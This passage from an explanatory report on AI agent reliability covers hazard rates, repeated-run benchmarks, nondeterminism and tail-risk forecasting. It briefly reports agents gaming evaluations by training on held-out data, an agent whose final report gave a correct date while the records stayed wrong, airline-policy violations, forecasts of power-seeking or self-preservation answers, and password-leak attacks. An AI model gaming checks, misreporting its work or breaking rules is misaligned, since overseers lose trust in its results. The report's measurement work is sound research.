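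A curve that combines many tasks can also mislead readers about what happens within each one. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours, half are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and the hazard rate is constant within each task. The agent succeeds on 73% of one-hour tasks. A single constant hazard rate would then predict 28% success at four hours and 8% at eight, but the actual averages are 45% and 36%. As tasks get longer, the agent fails nearly all the hard ones, and most of the remaining successes come from easy tasks, so the overall hazard rate appears to fall. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

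*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that mixtures of constant-hazard tasks can produce any METR-style curve whose 80% horizon is at most a quarter as long as its 50% horizon. All six models in the table above meet that condition. More precise data on single runs would not show whether the hazard rate within a task is constant, falling or rising, because all three can produce the same curve.

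Repeated runs can help show whether an agent's hazard rate changes during a task. If the rate is constant, the agent should be as likely to succeed in both of two runs of a one-hour task as in one run of an equally difficult two-hour task, because the total risk is the same. For a single run to have the same chance of success as the two short runs, its task must be more than twice as long if the hazard rate falls during a task, and less than twice as long if it rises.

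Zhao applied this test to METR's records and found no model whose 95% interval indicated a falling hazard rate. In METR's older data, comparisons between runs started at different times indicated a rising rate for all five frontier models. The newer data were less clear. The same comparisons indicated a rising rate for three of five frontier models, but none of ten gave that result when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times.

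The test depends on strong assumptions, including that difficult tasks are equally common at every length. Even if those hold, the hazard rate may rise because mistakes compound as an agent works, or because difficulty for agents grows faster than the time a human would need. Researchers could tell these apart by testing the same task at several lengths. Until they do, a buyer has no good reason to assume that an agent that has worked for an hour without failing is less likely to fail in the next.

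### Karpathy's march of nines

Engineers count reliability in nines, so 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. In an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Andrej Karpathy described the path from demo to product as a "march of nines", in which each additional nine takes about the same amount of work. A demo that works 90% of the time has only the first nine. He estimated that his team at Tesla got through two or three nines in about five years and said that self-driving still had more nines to go.

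Each added nine of reliability removes nine-tenths of the remaining failures, so each brings a smaller visible improvement than the last. Going from 90% to 99% prevents 90 failures in every 1,000 uses, while going from 99.9% to 99.99% prevents about one. Karpathy's claim that each nine takes the same effort is a judgement from experience, and he offered no measurements for it.

Ord's original model gives a similar result for time. Each extra nine of reliability divides the length of task an agent can handle by about ten, and it takes 3.3 doublings to regain that length. Horizons were doubling every seven months when he wrote, so each nine took about two years. METR's more recent estimate, according to Metavert, is a doubling every 129 days. At that pace, reliability on a task of fixed length gains a nine in about 14 months if the hazard rate is constant and in about two years if k is 0.6.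 METR expects horizons at high success rates to follow the same trend as those at 50% and 80%, but it has not measured them.

These figures suggest that even if each nine of reliability takes the same amount of work, as Karpathy argues, fast general progress can add several within a few years. But users who hand over longer tasks as soon as an agent can do half of them will still see a high failure rate.

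Another reply is that many jobs do not need the later nines. Karpathy accepts this for work in which mistakes do little harm, including much casual programming, but not for production software, where one error can expose the personal data of millions of people. A company can also gain a nine by narrowing what its tool does. If it can recognise the tasks that the steady agent fails, it can send them to staff, which raises the agent's success rate from 80% on all tasks to nearly 100% on the rest without any improvement in the model. Karpathy's argument is therefore strongest for tools that must handle any request without supervision and whose mistakes can do serious harm.

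### What zero failures can prove

Each additional nine of reliability takes more testing to prove. Suppose testers run an agent on 300 randomly chosen requests and see no failures. If the true failure rate is q, the chance of this happening is (1 − q)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when q is about 1%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1%. A rate just under that limit would cause nearly 10,000 failures in a million uses.

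Under the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after n tests without a failure is about 3/n. It therefore takes about 30,000 tests without a failure to show that an agent fails less than once in 10,000 requests, and about three million to show that it fails less than once in a million. A single failure among 300 tests raises the upper limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

The rule assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use. Thirty runs on each of ten tasks make 300 runs, but they provide little evidence of how a tool would perform on an eleventh task. In a January note, METR (2026) estimated that measuring a 99% time horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths. The grading must also be nearly perfect. If 2% of the tasks are broken, no agent can score above 98%, and every agent's 99% horizon will come out as zero.

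### Forecasting the worst request

Counting failures wastes information, because a request that produced a good answer may have been close to producing a bad one. Jones and colleagues developed a four-step method that gives each query a risk score and uses the highest scores to forecast how dangerous the worst query in a much larger set will be.

1. Estimate each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Testers can sample many answers and count, or calculate the chance of one specific answer directly from the model's word probabilities.
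2. Define the top-1/n quantile, Q(n), as the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches. Q(1,000) is roughly the risk of the worst query in a thousand.
3. Convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest. Plot these scores against the logarithm of how rare they are and fit a straight line.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in deployment, and convert the result back to a probability.

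The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the mathematics of record highs such as the worst flood in a century. For many kinds of data, the largest values follow a pattern called a Gumbel tail, which is straight on this scale.

Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁴ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. On a Gumbel tail, it shrinks by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries, to 2.25 and then 1.69, so the forecast for the worst query in 100,000 is 10^(−1.69), or about 2%. The worst of 1,000 test queries would produce the behaviour only once in a thousand answers, so a test with one answer per query would probably have missed it.

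Jones and colleagues also used the line to forecast the chance of at least one bad answer across all queries. That chance can be high even when no single query is very risky, because small chances add up over many queries.

Researchers tested the method on requests for dangerous information that the models should refuse, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability that any single query in a set of 10,000 to 90,000 would elicit such information. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low in 72%. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more than a factor of ten.

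The method also worked for questions about whether a model would choose actions that gave it more power or kept it running. On average, those forecasts were within five percentage points of the highest probability. The questions were multiple-choice, however, and a model may act differently when it has real tools.

All these tests drew the evaluation and deployment queries from the same source. Real users change what they ask, and people trying to break a model adapt to its defences. The largest simulated deployments were about a thousand times the size of the test set, far short of billions of queries. The line depends on ten scores, so a different sample of test queries can move it considerably.

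### Cheaper estimates and more predictable models

If a query produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, a tester would have to sample 10,000 answers, on average, to see one. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduced the number of samples needed by using importance sampling, an established method for estimating rare events. They altered the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers much more often. They then sampled from that version and weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. For example, an answer that the unsafe version gives 100 times as often counts as one-hundredth of an answer.

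The weighted average matched the results of ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 samples, Angell and colleagues could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method requires access to a model's internal workings, so the model's developer can use it, but a company that rents the model usually cannot.

The same study shows that a single attempt can miss failures that appear with repeated sampling. The researchers sent 313 harmful requests, without special tricks, to five fairly small open models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests when they took only its most likely answer, but gave at least one harmful reply to 74% when they sampled 10,000 answers per request. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the figures were 0.3% and 18%. Innocent rewording could also change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude,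 so an accurate estimate for one phrasing may be far off for another.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, examined why forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues go wrong. Some of the error is chance, since ten scores are a small sample. The true tail may also curve away from the straight line. The most dangerous errors occur when deployment includes a rare kind of request that the test set lacks, because the forecast is then too low. Schwarzer and Niekum tested eleven models on real user prompts marked as toxic, and for all eleven the method underestimated the worst-case risk that a reply would begin with an offensive word.

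A better forecasting formula can't solve this if common requests carry no information about rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore changed the model. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test group and a large group that stood in for deployment, used the small group to forecast the worst scores in the large one, and trained the model to reduce the forecasting error.

They tried this in a game where a language model must keep a password secret. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test group of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment group of 891 usually contained at least one. On new passwords, the training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks far less likely. In a simulated maze with rare traps, the error fell by a factor of 14. A version of the training designed to change the model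 as little as possible reduced the error on the toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2.

A model can also become more predictable by becoming consistently worse. In one trial without safeguards, the forecast improved but the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. Schwarzer and Niekum's main method prevents this by blocking training signals that would raise a risk score. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), which is small by current standards. The training also needs scores for a deployment-sized set of prompts. They expect the method to be most useful to developers who must make many forecasts from small test sets.

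## What happens when the same task is run again

When a task is run again, the best agents of 2026 repeat an earlier success far more often than the best agents of 2024 did. On hard business tasks, though, their scores still fall by between a quarter and a half when a task counts as solved only if every run succeeds.

### Customer-service agents from 2024 to 2026

Yao and colleagues built τ-bench around two invented businesses, an online shop with 115 tasks and an airline with 50. A second language model plays the customer. It is given a name, a request and some preferences, and brings them up in conversation as a person might. One customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop can only do one of these, she wants whichever saves her more money. When the conversation ends, a program compares the shop's database with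 the one correct final state and checks that the model being tested told the customer any figures she needed.

The database and the customer's instructions are the same in every run, but both models generate new wording each time. On the shop's tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single runs but had only about a 25% chance of succeeding in all eight runs of a task. That chance would have been 61% for a perfectly consistent agent, and just 2% (0.61⁸) if every task had been equally hard. GPT-4o therefore handled some tasks consistently, but more than half of its successes came on tasks that it failed at least once in eight attempts.

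The benchmark's successor, τ²-bench, adds telecom tasks in which the customer also has to carry out some of the steps. By 2026, frontier models routinely succeeded in more than 80% of single runs on the airline, retail and telecom tasks, according to *τ-knowledge*, a post by Sierra, which develops τ-bench and sells customer-service agents.

In 2024, GPT-4o scored only about 35% on the airline tasks. The comparison is rough because some of the original tasks were faulty. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known problems in 24 of the 50.

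Cheaper models still lose much of their score when they have to repeat a success. *SEATauBench* (Nguyen, Adila and colleagues, 2026) ran GPT-5-mini and two models whose weights anyone can download three times on each τ²-bench task in English. The models averaged 62% on single runs, but their rate of succeeding on all three runs was about two-thirds of that. Most of the failures were on tasks that succeeded in at least one of the nine runs. These made up 92% of the airline tasks, 96% of the retail tasks and all the telecom tasks.

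Running a task more times reveals more inconsistency. *Divergent Paths* (2026) reports results from running each of 200 preselected τ²-bench tasks 50 times. DeepSeek-V3.2 had mixed results on 94 of the tasks, Qwen3-Next-80B on 111 and GPT-5-mini on 123.

Agents do much worse when they first have to find the rules. In March 2026, Sierra added a simulated bank with 698 internal documents to its benchmark. An average task requires information from about 19 of them. GPT-5.2 led at first, with 25.5% on single runs and 9.3% when it had to succeed in all four runs. By May, GPT-5.5 had reached 37.4% and 20.6%. Its four-run score was 55% of its single-run score, compared with 36% for GPT-5.2, so consistency improved along with ability. At the start of December, Qwen3.8 Max led Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* with 51.3%, about twice the best single-run score in March, but that benchmark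 score does not measure repeated success.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) reports the most demanding test of repetition. The researchers ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance, and staff support at a bank and a consulting firm. Each run started with a fresh copy of the company's records. The grader failed an agent that made the wrong change, missed a required one or added one nobody had asked for. Many failed runs ended normally after valid changes to the records, so a company that watched only for error messages would have missed them.

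The table also includes CAR-bench, another test of agents that use tools.

| Test and model | Success on one run | Success on every run | Number of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench retail, GPT-4o (2024) | 61% | 25% | 8 |
| CAR-bench, Claude Opus 4.6 | 67% | 58% | 3 |
| CAR-bench, GPT-5.2 | 68% | 53% | 3 |
| τ-knowledge, GPT-5.5 | 37.4% | 20.6% | 4 |
| Li and colleagues' tasks, Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 20 |
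| Li and colleagues' tasks, Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 20 |
| Li and colleagues' tasks, Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 20 |

In 2024, GPT-4o's rate of success on all eight runs of a task was 41% of its single-run success rate. For Opus 5, the equivalent figure over twenty runs was 71%, a large improvement on a stricter test. But the improvement is uneven across models. Qwen3.8-27B was only 15 points behind Opus 5 on single runs, yet it was less than a quarter as likely to succeed on all twenty. It solved 89% of the tasks at least once, so a demonstration could show it doing almost any of them, but on nearly four-fifths of the tasks it succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

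### Sixty thousand runs of coding agents

In customer-service tests, some of the variation comes from the simulated customer, who may phrase a request differently each time. Coding tests don't have this source of variation because every run starts with the same instructions and files. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, carried out 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues with automatic tests. They ran every combination of three models, two scaffolds and two randomness settings ten times on each task.

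The three models were Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview, which is Qwen3-32B with extra training in coding, and Mistral's Devstral-2. All are open-weight and well below the frontier. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) cites another study from 2026 in which the strongest agent succeeded in 97.8% of its attempts on a sample from a related benchmark. An agent so close to 100% can't vary much between runs, so the exact figures for these three models don't apply to the best agents on the same kind of task.

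For each combination, the best of the ten scores was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points above the worst. With one scaffold, Qwen3-32B scored 21.4% on its worst run and 26.4% on its best, so a developer who ran it only once could have reported either score. Chance is enough to explain this spread. If an agent has a 24% chance of solving each of 500 tasks, its score will have a standard deviation of 1.9 points from run to run, and the measured standard deviation was 1.4. On a benchmark of 50 tasks, the scores would vary about three times as much.

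Results on individual tasks varied much more than the totals, where lucky and unlucky results partly cancel out. DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average run, 52.9% in at least one of five runs, and only 15.5% in all five. Devstral-2 was steadier, with 63.5% on an average run, 76.2% in at least one of five, and 49.1% in all five. DeepSWE-preview therefore solved about 37% of tasks in some runs but not others, compared with about 27% for Devstral-2.

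These figures come from different scaffolds, and the choice of scaffold can affect a score far more than random variation between runs. Devstral-2 scored 63.5% with a minimal scaffold the researchers wrote and 34.9% with R2E-Gym, a more elaborate scaffold that was used to train DeepSWE-preview.

### Why temperature 0 does not remove the variation

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how the software chooses among them. At higher temperatures, it picks less likely tokens more often. At temperature 0 it always takes the most likely one, so the same request should always produce the same answer.

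Setting the temperature to 0 often doesn't make a model's results repeatable in practice. In Bjarnason and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-32B's scores with R2E-Gym still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2% at that setting. The setting can also reduce performance. With the minimal scaffold, DeepSWE-preview's average fell from 31.4% at its recommended temperature to 20.4% at 0, while Devstral-2's average hardly changed.

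The variation starts with rounding. Computers store most fractions as floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps four significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 1,000 gives 1,000 after rounding, and adding another 0.4 gives 1,000 again. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 1,001.

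A server usually processes several users' requests together in a batch. Batch size can change how the hardware divides up its sums, and so the order in which it adds the numbers. Batches tend to be larger when the server is busy, so the answer one user gets can depend on how many other people are using the service. Bjarnason and colleagues cite a 2025 article by Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, as evidence that rounding and batch size affect results at temperature 0.

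These errors are tiny and usually make no difference, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, an error can change which one ranks first. Each new token depends on all the text before it, so once two runs differ by one token, they can diverge further. With the minimal scaffold, DeepSWE-preview's runs typically first differed at the 5th token at its recommended temperature and at the 56th at temperature 0.

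In one example at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B had to add a feature to the part of the web framework Django that splits long lists into pages. Two runs were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

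Early differences are only part of the explanation, because most do not change the result. Devstral-2's runs also diverged early, yet all five had the same outcome on 73% of tasks. When a task is well within an agent's ability or far beyond it, different sequences of actions usually produce the same outcome. The choice of actions probably matters most on tasks in between.

Providers can remove the effect of batch size with batch-invariant software, which adds each request's numbers in the same order however many other requests arrive. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) combined such software with temperature 0 for three small open models that operate a computer. The share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a Qwen model.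 Each model still solved fewer tasks in all three runs than it did in an average run, probably because the computers they operated did not respond identically each time.

Deterministic serving makes failures easier to reproduce, so developers can find the cause and check that a repair works. It does not correct wrong answers, and it guarantees the same output only for identical requests. Customers with the same problem rarely describe it in the same words.

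### Computer use, business software and long tasks

Agents that operate ordinary programs by clicking and typing have more chances to make mistakes than agents with purpose-built tools. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested agents of the first kind on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks. GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten runs, but about 36% in all ten. Over three runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most consistent of the larger models tested.

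| Model | One run | All three runs | All three runs, clearer instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 61.2% | 67.3% |
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 45.4% | 57.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 38.2% |

The last column shows that vague instructions cause some of the inconsistency. An agent may interpret a request in different reasonable ways on different runs, while the grader accepts only one of them. When the researchers rewrote the instructions to include what the grader would check, all three models became more consistent. Ordinary users have no grader to consult, but they can often say what went wrong. With up to five retries, Kimi K2.5 succeeded in all three runs on 63.4% of tasks when a simulated user explained what went wrong after each failed attempt, and on 49.6% when it was told only that it had failed.

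Work that spans several business programs is much harder. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 106 tasks in 23 real programs for jobs such as accounting, project management and healthcare administration. Most tasks took more than 100 steps. The best models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, each completed four tasks (3.8%), but Opus 4.7 earned 43.9% of the available partial credit. Shi and colleagues also gave four models three attempts at each task and kept the best partial score, which raised the overall result by about eight points. Retries therefore corrected some unlucky mistakes but left most of the work unfinished.

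One small mistake is enough to fail such a task. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 had to process an expense claim in three programs. It entered a bill with the date 19 March instead of 20 March, noticed the error and set out to correct it. Forty-one steps later it marked the bill as complete, but the date in the accounts was still wrong. Its final report gave the right date, so a manager who read only the report would have missed the error. The model earned 80% of the marks.

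Short tests can also poorly predict which model will do best on long tasks. In the tests by Khanal and colleagues, GLM-4.5 Air with the simpler scaffold had the highest success rate on tasks that take people up to five minutes, at 94.9%, one percentage point ahead of MiniMax M2.5. On tasks of two hours or more, MiniMax M2.5 succeeded 82.8% of the time and GLM-4.5 Air only 66.7%. The second scaffold let agents save notes, but none of the ten models completed more of the long tasks on average with it.

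Khanal and colleagues also compared how much success varied on tasks longer than 30 minutes and on shorter ones. For the four strongest models, the variance was about 2.4 to 2.6 times as large on the longer tasks. For the weakest, it was about a quarter as large. They regard a high ratio as a sign of capability, because a weak model fails at nearly all long tasks, so its results hardly vary.

Average success rates alone can explain most of this pattern. The variance of a pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success, so variance is greatest at 50% and small near 0% or 100%. Qwen3 32B succeeded on 72.7% of the shorter tasks and 48.8% of the longer ones. For those rates, the formula predicts 1.26 times as much variance on the longer tasks, which matches the ratio the researchers measured. Their figures therefore give little reason to think that an agent's repeated runs agree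 less often simply because a task is long.

### How many runs a comparison needs

A company choosing an agent usually cares how well it will do the company's own work rather than a benchmark. In September 2026, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka asked coding agents 584 times to improve the same program, which predicts whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late. They tested the finished programs on a million flights that the agents had not seen, and scored each program by the chance that it would rank a late flight above a punctual one. The original program scored 0.715.

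The main experiment combined three scaffolds with two open-weight models and ran each of the six combinations 52 times. Among runs that followed the rules, a typical combination's scores had a standard deviation of 0.0107, which was larger than the 0.0095 gap between the averages of the best and worst combinations. A team that compared two scaffolds on the same model by running each three times would have chosen the worse one 28% to 44% of the time. In a further experiment, a larger model raised the average score by 0.0091, but if each model had been run once, the smaller one would still have scored higher 28% of the time.

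Doing a few runs was much more useful for finding a good program than for ranking agents. Keeping the best of three runs raised the median score from 0.741 to 0.749, and keeping the best of ten raised it to 0.755. This policy first rejected programs that broke the rules. Ten of the 312 runs in the main experiment broke them, for example by training on data reserved for evaluation. Those ten included the seven highest scores, so a team that kept the highest score without checking would have chosen a program that broke the rules.

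Some of the gain was also specific to the year of the data, since the programs kept only about a third of their improvement on flights from the following year. The models ran on outside companies' servers, so some of the variation may have come from changes there. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka point out that a provider can change a model's build, load or routing at any time.

The number of runs a comparison needs depends on how large the difference is relative to the variation between runs. They use this approximation:

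n = 16 × (s/d)²

The number of runs needed to compare two agents depends on the standard deviation between runs and the true difference between the agents' averages. With that many runs of each agent, a comparison has an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If there is no real difference, it still has a 5% chance of finding one.

In Bjarnason and colleagues' coding tests, the median standard deviation of an agent's score across repeated runs was 1.5 points. With that much variation, detecting a 2-point difference between two agents takes nine runs of each, or 9,000 task attempts on all 500 issues. Detecting a 1-point difference takes 36 runs of each. For a 2-point difference, the number of runs per agent ranges from two at the smallest standard deviation they observed to 13 at the largest.

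Developers often report improvements of 2 or 3 points after one run of each agent. If the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points, an agent that is really 2 points worse will score higher in about 17% of such comparisons. Averaging nine runs of each agent reduces that to about 0.2%.

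## What happens when the wording, the tools or the conversation change

Running the same task again shows how much results vary by chance, but in deployed use the conditions vary too. Customers word the same request differently, suppliers rename database fields, servers time out, and people remember details halfway through a conversation. Agents released up to May 2026 mostly coped with simulated technical faults, but many lost accuracy when someone reworded the task. In 2025, models did much worse when users gave their instructions a piece at a time. It is unclear how far this still applies to the best models of late 2026.

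### Fifteen models under altered conditions

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with the oldest dating from March 2024. The final version of their study appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Each model attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions with short, known answers that may require an agent to search the web, read files or run code. Each also attempted the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that remained after the researchers excluded 24 with known faults.

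Every agent first ran each task five times under normal conditions. The researchers then changed one thing at a time. For one test, GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task in the style of a hurried person, with typos, abbreviations and missing words. In another, software injected faults into 20% of tool calls, such as time-outs, server errors and messages that the agent had made too many requests. In a third, the data arrived in a different format, so that "flight_number" became "flightNumber" and "14:00:00" became "2:00 PM". After each task, the agent also rated its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100.

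In real use, several of these changes can happen at once. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) varies repetition, rewording and tool faults together to measure how they interact, but it tested older models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o.

### Consistency, robustness, predictability and safety

Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into four dimensions. Consistency covers whether repeated runs have the same outcome, follow similar steps and use similar amounts of time and money. Its most important part is outcome consistency, which for a single task is

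(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in half its runs scores 0, and one that always succeeds scores 1. At p = 0.9 the score is 0.8², or 0.64.

Testing an agent with five runs makes it look steadier than it is. On average, the measured score is too high by 4p(1 − p)/5, where p is the agent's true success rate on the task. If the agent succeeds 90% of the time, the score averages 0.71 instead of 0.64. If it succeeds half the time, the score averages 0.2 instead of 0.

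Figures from an earlier preprint make agents look less consistent than the ICML version does. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the team's results site, the original formula gave a score of 0 to any task on which the runs disagreed. An agent that succeeded four times out of five scored 0, whereas the corrected formula gives 0.36.

Robustness is accuracy under changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 60% to 48% when the wording changes has a robustness of 0.8.

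Predictability is how well an agent's confidence matches its results. It includes both calibration and discrimination, which is the chance that the agent gave a random success a higher confidence than a random failure. Random ratings would score 0.5 on discrimination. An agent that reports 70% confidence on every task and gets 70% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help a user decide which answers to check. The Brier score combines both properties. In the Princeton version, it is 1 minus the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, with a success counted as 1 and a failure as 0.

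The safety metric covers how often an agent breaks rules, such as by skipping an identity check, and how serious the violations are. GPT-4o judged both from the records of each run. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. It leaves out safety because an average could hide a rare disaster.

None of these scores is a reliability figure in the engineering sense, so an overall score of 0.89 doesn't mean that an agent has an 89% chance of working. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that the field has not agreed on what counts as a failure for an agent or what range of requests a reliability claim should cover.

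### Simulated faults and reworded tasks

The table compares two OpenAI models released about four months apart. The GAIA scores are from the *Benchmark* page of Princeton's tracker, and the τ-bench scores are from its *GPT-5.2* and *GPT-5.5* pages.

| Measure | GPT-5.2, GAIA | GPT-5.5, GAIA | GPT-5.2, τ-bench | GPT-5.5, τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 33.2% | 62.8% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
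| Robustness to tool faults | 0.62 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to new formats | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Robustness to paraphrases | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Calibration | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Overall reliability | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

Across all 15 models, Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of releases but overall reliability improved only slightly. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 was nearly twice as accurate as GPT-5.2 but hardly more consistent. The Princeton researchers conclude that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. The version of GPT-5.2 in the table scored lower overall than GPT-5.5, though, mainly because tool faults reduced its accuracy by 38%.

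The other 14 agents kept at least 95% of their GAIA accuracy when the researchers injected faults. The fault rate was set at 20%, but the test was milder than that. According to the published pseudocode, the software that injected a fault also retried the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. All three retries fail 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so an agent would see an error on only about 2% of its calls. In a task with ten calls, it would see no errors about 81% of the time.

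New data formats also did little harm, with every agent keeping at least 91% of its accuracy on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues warn that they tested only a small sample of the changes that occur in deployment, where a company may reorganise a whole database or replace one version of a tool with another. A change in content can also cause a failure even when every component works. Pan and colleagues give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure and presents it as current to a technician, who follows it.

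Paraphrases did more damage. The median agent kept 82% of its GAIA accuracy, and the agent with the highest overall reliability on GAIA kept only 77%, dropping from 68.5% accuracy to about 53%. Most recent models handled paraphrases well on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the airline tasks allow only a few valid actions, so a slight misreading does limited harm, whereas on GAIA it can lead an agent to run a completely different web search.

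Some of the lost accuracy may come from the paraphrases rather than the agents. One published example asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, according to the most recent census. A paraphrase names France and Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify them, and asks only for "recent" census data. If other paraphrases lost details that affect the answer, GAIA's grader would have marked reasonable responses wrong.

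### Knowing when an answer is wrong

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, and Claude models were generally the best calibrated. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models got worse. GPT-5.5 followed this pattern. A business that wants an agent to pass doubtful cases to staff needs good discrimination. Pan and colleagues would count a handover as a success if the agent had recognised that its reasoning was incomplete or unsupported.

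On the airline tasks, this approach would have helped little. For most models, the answers with the highest confidence were no more accurate than answers chosen at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did even modestly better.

Newer agents also broke fewer rules. Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024, broke at least one on 64% of the airline tasks, compared with 5% for GPT-5.2 and 6% for GPT-5.5. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. The newest agents rarely committed severe violations, but the grader was GPT-4o, which can miss violations or report ones that did not happen.

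### Problems with the overall score

An agent that fails every task is perfectly consistent. In Princeton's tests, Claude 3 Haiku completed only 20.5% of the airline tasks, yet scored 0.76 for outcome consistency and 1.00 for robustness to both faults and paraphrases. On GAIA, its accuracy was 12.9% and its outcome consistency was 0.84, as high as any agent's. These scores mainly reflect that it failed regularly and had little room to get worse under new conditions.

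The ranking also depends on the weights. If only consistency counted, Claude 3 Haiku would beat GPT-5.5 on GAIA by 0.71 to 0.61. Rabanser and colleagues say equal weighting is a choice and users should look at the measures relevant to their own work. A company that uses an agent to suggest ideas may not want the same suggestions every time.

The reliability scale makes progress look smaller than it is, because even the weakest agent scored 0.69 out of 1, averaged over both benchmarks. The most accurate agent was 63 percentage points more accurate than the weakest, which closed 76% of the gap to perfect accuracy. Its reliability score was only 0.16 higher, but that closed about half the gap to a perfect score, so reliability lagged behind accuracy by less than the raw numbers suggest.

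The evidence is also narrow. Rabanser and colleagues used only two benchmarks with one scaffold each, and a different scaffold might have changed the results. With only 26 airline tasks, each task counts for almost four percentage points. They set the temperature to zero wherever they could, which may have made agents look more consistent than they would at settings chosen for accuracy.

The team corrected several faults before publishing its final GAIA results. Agents had been able to open a file containing the answers, see the benchmark's name in file paths and find copies of the answers online. A missing software component had also made them fail every task that needed a particular type of spreadsheet. Removing the faulty τ-bench tasks mainly improved calibration, because a wrong answer key makes a confident, correct agent look overconfident.

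### Whether capability makes reliability a separate question

In an appendix, Rabanser and colleagues discuss the objection that there is no need to measure reliability separately at all, because it will follow if capability keeps improving. The reasoning is that a model that succeeds at everything is automatically consistent and robust, and can accurately report 100% confidence.

They accept the argument for a perfect model, just as a classifier that makes no mistakes can't be unfair to any group. But current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and researchers keep creating harder benchmarks as models improve. Two agents with the same accuracy below 100% can still differ as much as the steady and erratic agents that both averaged 80%. An agent that does well on a benchmark can also lose accuracy after a minor change in the input.

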